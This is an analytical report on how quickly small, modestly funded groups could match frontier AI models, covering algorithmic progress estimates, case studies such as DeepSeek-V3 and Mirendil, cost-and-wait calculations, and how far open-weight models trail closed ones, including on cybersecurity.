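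Companies' own figures for progress may include some gains that a smaller run would not get. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies calculate these figures. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company reports a gain of about 3. But the larger run may have made the new methods look better. To remove that effect, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods might then need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5.

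Davidson thinks the bias is probably small, because compute grows only a few-fold between measurements, and asks companies to publish the corrected figures. The record-holder trend lines behind the highest estimates of g largely avoid this bias, since they track the least compute used to reach a fixed score. Davidson is interested in whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. To be useful to a small group, the same test would have to extend down to the size of training run the group can afford.

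### What released models show

Loss in a laboratory run is only an indirect measure of the abilities that matter to users or regulators. Mertens and colleagues instead analysed the benchmark scores of released models. Their regression separates the effect of compute from progress shared across developers and from each developer's own "secret sauce", such as private data, better engineering or a stronger model to learn from.

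Extra compute contributed most to progress at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the period, the score rose by 2.5 on the paper's log-odds scale. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own techniques 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3. By contrast, small models reached a fixed low score with less and less compute, and shared progress and developers' own techniques made up for the lost compute about equally.

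Some of the data behind the frontier result is doubtful. For several private models, Mertens and colleagues used compute estimates from an independent website, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Compute remained the main driver when they left these estimates out. The study excludes reasoning models.

Mertens and colleagues' finding that technique matters most below the frontier need not contradict the laboratory work. Their record-holding small models used at least 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, over a thousand times more than the largest laboratory runs, and the models' scores reflect better data and fine-tuning, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. The same dataset also hints at scale dependence. When Mertens and colleagues ran their regression separately on the larger and smaller halves of the major developers' models, the coefficients, converted into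 compute, gave a shared gain of about 50-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones. This is weak evidence, because each half has only 61 models and the small-model effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Better data seems to help small runs more than better algorithms do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment posted on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or 15 over the six years. That is roughly what a very small run could gain from public material alone, on fairly easy tests and without synthetic data. Careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre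 text as well.

Outsiders lack access to the private half of the small-model gains. With only the shared half, the compute needed for that low score would have fallen about 7.5-fold instead of 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. However, their estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show that these companies have any advantage over small developers at a given level of compute. The clearest advantages belong to Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese company 01.AI, so the study provides little evidence about the secrets followers would most want.

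### How know-how travels

Much of what a developer learns becomes public through papers and open code. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists ways the rest can reach rivals. Researchers gossip and change employers, and outsiders work out methods from scraps of public information. Knowing that a competitor has made a method work also helps, because a company will then put far more effort into it.

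Two cases suggest how long it takes others to reproduce a new AI capability. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1.

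Hiring is the expensive way to acquire know-how. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so 30 people at that rate would cost over $10 million a year. Copying also takes time, even when the method is fully known, because a training run may last three months.

According to the same essay, copying is unlikely to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, because large developers also read the literature and hire from smaller ones. But a group that only wants to repeat an old result loses nothing if its rivals also have the know-how, as long as the know-how eventually reaches the group.

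### What a small group gets free, late or not at all

Published work is free, and it includes most of the inventions with large measured gains: the Transformer, the balance between model size and training data, mixture-of-experts, and the standard optimisers. Open projects also supply whole training recipes and filtered datasets. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, including GRPO, a reinforcement learning technique.

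Methods that a company keeps private tend to reach other groups late, after those groups have seen what its product can do. Reasoning methods are the best example. Inventions that work better at larger scale may be especially hard to keep secret, because their advantage becomes more obvious as training runs grow. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a bad version might then beat an LSTM 100-fold and attract immediate attention. But only a group able to run experiments at the necessary scale would notice the advantage.

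Some advantages may never reach small groups. A company need not release the examples it buys from experts, its practice tasks for reinforcement learning, or its records of failed experiments, and a departing employee can take only part of that knowledge. Inventions that help only in training runs larger than a group can afford are useless to it until chips become cheaper.

Reinforcement learning may be partly out of reach for a similar reason. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reward its successes, and Forethought cites work in which small models levelled off well below large ones. Nobody has measured how the saving changes with scale, but if the saving rises steeply, a group would first need a strong pre-trained model, its own or one that someone else has released.

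## How close have small teams already come?

A group that trains its own model needs chips, training data, know-how and staff. Headlines about cheaply made models usually give only the price of the chips for a single training run. The cases below look quite different when everything else is counted.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million run

The best-known cheap model is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and which performed about as well as the leading American models without extended reasoning. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia had altered to comply with American export rules. The $5.6 million often quoted for the model is the rent for the final run's 2.788 million chip-hours, at $2 an hour. Many people took this figure as the cost of making the model, although DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier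 research and trial runs.

A rule of thumb gives the size of the run. Training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, a token being a short chunk of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a 150th of the compute behind Grok 4.

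If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of its research computing as final runs did at MiniMax and Z.ai (23 and 12 per cent), that computing would have cost between $24 million and $46 million in total. This is only a rough guide, because those shares cover all of each company's research, not the work behind a single model. Data and salaries are extra, and the technical report lists about 200 authors. The estimate also assumes rented chips, and a newcomer would have to find somebody willing to lease 2,048 H800s in one cluster, as DeepSeek had.

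The cost of DeepSeek-V3 was probably within a small group's means as early as 2024, but DeepSeek had several times too many people to count as a small group.

### Mirendil: one researcher and many agents

In October 2026 a US startup called Mirendil reported that one researcher, directing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), had trained a coding model, Mirendil-Base, from scratch. The company's funding announcement, *Mirendil Raises $1B to Democratize Frontier AI R&D* (Mirendil, 2026), gives the time as three and a half months and the cost as less than $10 million of compute.

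According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the project's code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. The researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. The $10 million figure is much more complete than DeepSeek's because it covers the agents' own usage, data processing and preliminary experiments as well as the final run. At the H100 price and utilisation assumed earlier, it would buy about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The final run therefore probably used no more than twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, and it may have used much less.

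Mirendil tested the model by measuring how well it predicted the code in seven outside repositories, all published after its training, so that it could not have memorised them. The score is in bits per byte, a byte being roughly one character of code. If a model gives the next byte a probability p, its score on that byte is −log₂ p, and lower is better. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives the averages:

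| Model | Kind of model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | General, post-trained | 0.193 |
| Mirendil-Base | Coding, pre-trained only | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.3 | General, post-trained | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | General, pre-trained only | 0.243 |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | General, pre-trained only | 0.247 |

Mirendil-Base came second, though its score was closer to last place than to first. The score of 0.222 means that it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of 85.7 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for Kimi K3 and 84.3 per cent for Nemotron.

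The test also favours Mirendil-Base in two ways. It measures how well a model predicts raw text, which is what a base model learns to do in pre-training, its only training. Post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at this, so Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were at a disadvantage. The comparison with the DeepSeek and Nemotron base models is fairer in that respect, but those are general models and Mirendil-Base specialises in code. Mirendil has good evidence that a cheap specialist model can beat expensive general models at the specialist's own subject. However, Mirendil reported the scores itself, and, as EconoTimes points out, they measure prediction and not performance on an independent test of coding tasks.

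Mirendil has since post-trained the model into one called Fern. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts Fern's size at between 100 and 500 billion parameters and describes the post-training as brief. Fern can take in up to 10 million tokens at once, or nearly 500,000 lines of code. As of late October, Mirendil had tested this on RULER, a standard benchmark for handling long texts, but had not yet published its full results or opened the model to users.

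Two larger models, which the $10 million doesn't cover, were in training at the same time. Mirendil-Base-Large, with 0.5 to 2 trillion parameters, was about 80 per cent finished in October, and Mirendil-Base-XL, with 2 to 10 trillion, was about 19 per cent finished. Under the usual rule that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, a model with ten times the parameters takes about a hundred times the compute. If Mirendil follows that rule, its largest model will cost far more than a small group could afford.

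The single researcher worked at an unusual company, Mirendil. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 20, drawn from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Behnam Neyshabur, the chief executive, had co-led research on reasoning for Google's Gemini models. The other founder, Harsh Mehta, had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research, at times working alone. Mirendil raised $200 million in June 2026 and $1 billion in November, at a valuation that the Wall Street Journal put at $5 billion. The project and the company's headcount fit the definition of a small group, but its funding does not.

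The case is good evidence that one very well-placed expert can now do work that recently took a large team, but much weaker evidence about what thirty competent engineers could do with $10 million and no history at a leading developer.

### Kimi K3: near the frontier with fewer chips

Kimi K3, the model that beat Mirendil-Base, also came from a follower, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released it in July 2026. Fortune (2026) placed it at about the level of Fable, Anthropic's leading model. R&D World reported that it had overtaken Fable in one ranking, though the result was still preliminary. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier that year that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on research and efficiency.

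*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an online essay, describes how Moonshot replaced most of the model's attention layers, the parts of a Transformer that relate each token to the others, with a design that needs less compute on long texts. Its engineers then wrote low-level chip code to make the new design fast enough to train a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. They used the compute this saved for reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks inside 51 million small virtual computers. Moonshot also changed how layers pass information to one another, and in its experiments this matched the ordinary design's performance with 20 per cent less training compute.

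Moonshot is not a small group in the sense used here. It raised about $1 billion in a single funding round in 2024, and writing chip code, designing new layers and running millions of practice environments takes several specialised teams. There is no firm figure for K3's training compute, so the claim that it used "far less than the leaders" rests mostly on Zhang's account and the known shortage of advanced chips in China. Still, K3 shows that a company well outside the top five in computing power can come close to the frontier, at least for a time. That is some evidence for the stronger prediction, that followers will match the best models of the day, but only for followers with hundreds of millions of dollars.

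Chips alone would not have been enough. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the French company Mistral trained its Large 4 model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. That is nearly twice as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and each is more than twice as powerful. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters and came out three months after K3. Yet it scored 38 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, behind open models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Mistral is well funded and has years of experience, so a newcomer with the same chips would probably do worse.

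### What a thousand dollars buys

Individuals can now train language models for about $1,000. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a 3.8-billion-parameter model that Vergnes wrote in the evenings, debugged on a gaming card and trained in 43 hours on eight rented B200 chips. It scored 0.384 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2 and 0.310 for the $1,000 version of Karpathy's nanochat.

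The $998 doesn't include the evenings of work and debugging. More importantly, the resulting model is far from dangerous. Estimated at six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than DeepSeek-V3. The model comfortably beats the best openly described model of 2019, but that model could barely stay on one subject for a page.

Parameter counts can make such projects sound larger than they are. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on only 5.4 billion tokens, or two per parameter, when the usual advice for an ordinary design is about twenty. The write-up is more interesting as an example of free know-how. In this mixture-of-experts design, a component called a router chooses which parts of the network handle each token. If the developer has it choose only one part during training,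 the router receives almost no signal to learn from and its choices stay random. Having it choose two fixes the problem. A beginner who hadn't read this one web page could waste a whole training run on that mistake.

Small models can do considerably more when the task is narrow. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained models from scratch only on records of AI agents working on code, then tested them on 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. A model with 905 million parameters, smaller than GPT-2, solved 34 of them, and one with 22.8 million solved 3. Chai counts this as training with no general pre-training and no teacher. But the records come from coding agents that presumably run on much larger models, so this is a form of distillation by the definition used here, and the small model is cheap partly because someone else paid for the large one.

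Small laboratories can also find better methods themselves. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026) describes a method in which the model reads and predicts bundles of neighbouring tokens, instead of single ones, for the first 20 to 40 per cent of training. Each step in this phase covers more text for the same compute. In a test on models with 10 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were in use at a time, the method reached the same loss as ordinary pre-training two to three times as fast. The finished model has the same design as one trained ordinarily.

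The method saves compute by using more text. The improved run used 2 trillion tokens, while the ordinary run it matched used 1.05 trillion. This trade suits a small group, which has too few chips to train on all the public text anyway, better than a large developer that is running short of good data. The ordinary run took roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $10,000 of chip time at the prices used above. The method is therefore at least one possible exception to Josephson's argument that the most valuable inventions take large amounts of compute to discover. It would no longer be an exception if the saving shrank in runs hundreds of times larger, the scale at which a small group with $10 million would want to use it.

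### Which of the four needs still holds small groups back?

Chips are the easiest of the four to price. Small groups have for some time been able to rent enough for a run like DeepSeek-V3's, but they still depend on the goodwill of a few suppliers. Mirendil uses chips from Google and Nvidia, which have both invested in it. An unknown group with the same money would not have those connections.

How easily a small team can get training data depends heavily on the subject. Code is about the easiest case, because the public supply is enormous and a computer can check whether a program works. Mirendil and Chai both had their successes with code. Groups that lack their own data can use stronger models to generate it. Thinking Machines, a startup with $2 billion in funding, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data. A group that wanted a model skilled at practical laboratory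 work would find far less data to collect and no quick way to check it.

Know-how seems to separate the successes from the rest. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a typical failure. A team gets 100 H100s for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and gathers whatever data is to hand. Six months later, nobody uses the result. That team had about 216,000 chip-hours, worth over $400,000 and equal to a thirteenth of DeepSeek-V3's final run. Guides like this one let teams avoid basic mistakes, but they are less help with the judgement that Mirendil's researcher supplied, such as knowing which small experiment to believe before spending millions on a large run.

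The need for staff has changed the most in 2026. Agents can do most of the programming. ProgramBench tests whether agents can rebuild a piece of software from its compiled form and its documentation. In a paper published in May, none of nine models fully solved any task, and the best came close on 3 per cent. By late October, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 18.5 per cent and came close on 70.5 per cent.

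The same article describes a second project with very little human labour. Resolution, an alignment research organisation, had agents translate a famous 1964 theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in a week for an estimated $135,000. A researcher intervened at about 30 points, and substantial tidying followed. The computer rejected any false step at once, whereas in training a model, a poor choice of data may come to light only after weeks of expensive computing, if at all. This is probably why Mirendil kept a person in charge of judging results while it handed over the programming.

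Agents help a small group more by reducing the number of experts it must recruit than by saving money. At the junior salaries given earlier, thirty researchers would cost about $3 million over three and a half months, well under what Mirendil allowed for computing. But a few thousand people at most have helped to train a very large model, and the leading developers employ many of them, so a group can recruit one such person much more easily than thirty.

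Mirendil began without a model of its own, so its agents must at first have run on models trained by others. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using its models to build competing services, and the company told the Wall Street Journal that such terms are standard among providers. A group can avoid these restrictions by running its agents on an open-weight model, though such models are less capable. The largest developers also have this kind of help, and Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code. Agents therefore make it easier for a small group to repeat old work, but they do not obviously bring the group closer to the frontier.

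## When could a group with ten million dollars match today's best models?

Mirendil spent less than $10 million on computing for its coding model, so that is a natural budget to ask about. Suppose a group has a budget B for one training run, and repeating one of today's best models would now cost K. Each year, better methods and data divide the compute needed by g, and the price of a given amount of compute falls by a factor of h. After t years the same model costs K ÷ (g × h)ᵗ. Setting this equal to B and taking logarithms gives the waiting time in years:

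T = ln(K/B) ÷ ln(g × h)

If K is $1 billion, g is 3 and h is 1.3, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, to $256 million after one year, $66 million after two, $17 million after three and $4.3 million after four. It reaches $10 million after about 3.4 years. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of K, errors in K have a limited effect, and doubling K adds six months. Errors in g matter more, since raising g from 3 to 10 nearly halves the wait.

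### What a frontier run costs now

The largest training run of known size is still Grok 4's, from 2025. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, Grok 4's 400 million chip-hours would cost about $1.1 billion.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts training costs from Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Those figures cover only energy and wear on the hardware, while a group that rents its chips also pays the owner's profit.

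The developers' total spending suggests a higher figure. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development. If that share still holds, and final runs still take a tenth of research and development compute as they did in 2024, OpenAI is spending about $2.5 billion a year on final runs for all its released models combined. Jeetu Patel, the president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, puts the cost of a single frontier model even higher, at $3 billion to $5 billion, in 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, a Chinese financial news item. Patel gives no breakdown, and Cisco sells equipment to the companies doing the spending.

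A K of $1 billion is therefore a round number near the low end of the plausible range, and $5 billion is a reasonable high case.

### How fast compute is getting cheaper

The 49 per cent yearly growth in chip performance per dollar corresponds to an h of 1.49, and Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

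These are purchase prices, but small groups usually rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Newer chips do more per dollar of purchase price, but a renter who switches to them benefits only if the owner passes on the saving.

An h of 1.3 is a cautious compromise between the purchase trend and the rental market. If h is 1.49, the wait shortens from 3.4 years to 3.1, and if prices don't fall, it lengthens to 4.2.

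### The waiting times

The table uses a K of $1 billion and an h of 1.3.

| g | Where the figure comes from | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 60 | Scher's highest estimate, 2025 | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |

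These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, since they depend on g and h staying constant for years at a time, which neither has ever done. They also cover only the wait until a group could afford the run, and the work itself would take more time. Mirendil's project took three and a half months, which is not much shorter than the shortest waits in the table.

The waits in the table can be checked without an estimate of g. Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2 seven years later at 1/600 of the original cost, which works out at a 2.5-fold fall a year for g and h together. At that rate a hundredfold fall takes five years, longer than any wait in the table, though GPT-2 was a very small model.

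### What could lengthen the wait

**Scale.** At the end of the 3.4-year wait, chips would be 2.4 times cheaper and $10 million would buy about 10²⁵ FLOP. Better methods and data would have to cut the compute needed by a further factor of 41 at that size. A run that large gets the known improvements that depend on scale, but may miss later ones that help only larger runs. If g is 2.23 for the group instead of 3, the group waits another 11 months.

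**Experiments.** In the basic calculation, the whole budget goes on the final run. Z.ai's final runs took only 12 per cent of its research computing, and at that share a group with $10 million has $1.2 million for the run itself. MiniMax's 23 per cent looks more encouraging, but Denain and Wu attribute about 40 per cent of the company's final-run spending to a video model, whose cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. (This is a lower bound, because they could not remove the video research from the total as well.)

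A group repeating one known result should need fewer experiments, so 12 per cent is probably too pessimistic for a well-informed group. It may be about right for one with no contacts at the leading developers.

**Chips.** At October's price, $10 million rents about 1,700 H100s for three months, if that many are available. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or similar chips, and half the suppliers it asked had sold out. Most large suppliers also wanted contracts of at least a year. On a one-year contract, the same money rents only about 420 chips, which would need the full year to do the same training run.

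Chip supply may not improve quickly. The leading developers have been renewing the leases on their old chips, which keeps them off the market. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory made up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, and memory prices rose steeply in 2026. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October. However, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

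Higher rents cause only a modest delay, since doubling them adds six months at a g of 3, as does doubling K. Refusal by suppliers is a bigger problem, because an unknown group that none of them will serve has to wait however cheap chips become.

**Reinforcement learning.** During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and at most 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. At 10 per cent, a given number of operations costs three and a half times as much as at 35 per cent. Developers have also been moving effort into this stage. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A price calculated from FLOP at pre-training efficiency will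 therefore be too low for a model that gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning.

The model also needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score attempts. A group can buy some from startups that now specialise in building them, but cheaper chips do not make practical laboratory work easier to score.

**Data and staff.** Licensed archives and examples written by paid experts do not get cheaper at the rate of g × h. If these costs total D, the group has only B − D left for computing. Spending half of the $10 million this way lengthens the wait by six months when g is 3. If D is larger than B, waiting for cheaper compute will never make the project affordable. Some of the leaders' data is also not for sale.

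In an earlier study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs and hardware for 47 to 67 per cent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time for a group with $10 million, then all of them together.

| Assumption | Wait at g = 3 | Wait at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3.4 years | 1.8 years |
| A frontier run costs $5 billion | 4.6 years | 2.4 years |
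| Compute stops getting cheaper | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
| The final run gets 12 per cent of the budget | 4.9 years | 2.6 years |
| Half the budget goes on data and staff | 3.9 years | 2.1 years |
| All four changes | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |

With $100 million, all four changes together give 6.1 years at a g of 3 and 2.9 years at a g of 10. The two columns differ widely throughout, so better estimates of g would narrow the answer more than better estimates of what frontier runs cost.

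### What AI agents may shorten

Agents should reduce staff costs before other costs. Epoch AI reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. The use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month, which suggests they find agents worth paying for. Agents also get cheaper to run as the price of using trained models falls.

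Agents could also help with some of the other obstacles by filtering text, writing programming environments and finding out why a run is wasting chip time. They may also choose experiments better than an inexperienced team would, leaving more of the budget for the final run. But every experiment still needs chips, and an agent cannot obtain a rival's private data or make a supplier lease chips. Agents also cannot yet replace the whole team. When Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, samples of its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

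Agents might have their largest effect by raising g. If they help researchers everywhere find better methods, and those methods spread, g could rise from 3 towards 10 and shorten the basic wait by about a year and a half. The leading developers would get the better methods first.

### Where the frontier will be by then

The best models will have improved by the time a group with ten million dollars can match today's. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and the compute they use fivefold. If both trends lasted another 3.4 years, the largest run would use more than 200 times as much compute as today's and cost around $70 billion.

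The industry may not be able to keep that up, although there is little sign of it slowing so far. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. In the basic case, the group with $10 million would match the best models of 2026 in the spring of 2030. Even if its largest rivals had kept their spending on each training run at today's level, they would still be spending a hundred times as much as the group.

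## Can a small group start from someone else's model instead?

A group with $10 million that trains everything itself would, in the basic case, wait about 3.4 years to match today's best models, while one that uses another developer's model waits only a few months. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3. The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, had reached the same general level about two months earlier.

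A group can adapt an open-weight model, distil a stronger model or steal a model's weights. The table compares these routes with training from scratch.

| Route | Rough cost | Skill needed | What an overseer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model | Free download, about $50 an hour to run a very large model, plus any further training | Fine-tuning, which public guides explain | A download like thousands of others and a small chip rental |
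| Distilling a closed model | From about $40,000 for a narrow skill | Choosing questions and filtering answers | Heavy use of the seller's service |
| Distilling an open-weight model | Chip time | The same | A small chip rental |
| Stealing weights | Little computing, but an expensive break-in | Expert intruders or an insider | The break-in, if the company notices it |
| Training from scratch | About $1 billion today | A full research team, or a rare expert with agents | A very large order for chips |

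### Starting from published weights

A small group that starts from an open-weight model doesn't have to do the pre-training itself, and further training can improve the model a great deal. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Both use the same pre-trained model, and "every gain comes from post-training", according to the company's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is also Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, according to the Kimi blog. Both companies have specialist teams and equipment that a small group lacks, so their results don't show how much thirty people could improve a published model.

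Some users won't need to adapt the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached the browser's users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Vergnes spent the same amount training a model that beat GPT-2.

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so they fit in the memory of 18 H100s. Renting that many costs about $50 an hour at October's price, and no supplier would find the order unusual.

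*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to watch for misuse, block accounts or withdraw the model. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

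### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers measure the capability lag between open and closed models in two directions. For a backward lag, they start from an open model and count back to the day a closed model first did as well. For a forward lag, they start from a closed model and count the days until an open model matches it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models trailed closed ones, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the Kimi weights came out. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

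Raschka's dates also give an upper limit of 148 days for one forward lag, because the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and its weights came out 148 days later. The forward lag of Claude Fable 5.2, which led in December with 368, is unknown because no open model has matched it yet. SemiAnalysis describes an older case, in which DeepSeek-V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

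The forward lag matters more for safety because it measures how long a new dangerous capability takes to become freely available. A backward lag measured on the day of an open release shows the gap when it is smallest. Neither lag includes any time the developer had the closed model before releasing it.

A small difference in score can change the measured lag a great deal. Ergo scored 14 points, or about 4 per cent, below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which put it another 84 days behind. A developer can gain a few points by training a model on questions much like those in a benchmark, even if the model gets no better at anything else. The model then looks months closer to the frontier than it is.

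*How far behind are open models?* suggests how large this effect might be. In its analysis, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on eight with private questions. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so tuning may hide about four months of the lag, though the private benchmarks may also test different skills.

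The choice of index also matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but scored 55 to Fable's 53 on another index from the same testing company (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Averaging over several months reduces the noise from single releases. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 analysis.

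Cybersecurity is the best-measured dangerous skill. In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

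That narrowing may not have lasted. AISI used closed models from before April 2026 for its comparison. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier, based on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the gap they found roughly agrees with Barry's.

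A model can also be much further behind in one skill than in others. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability at its release. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American governments, found it far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws into working attacks, The Decoder reports. The only figure for biology is rough. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

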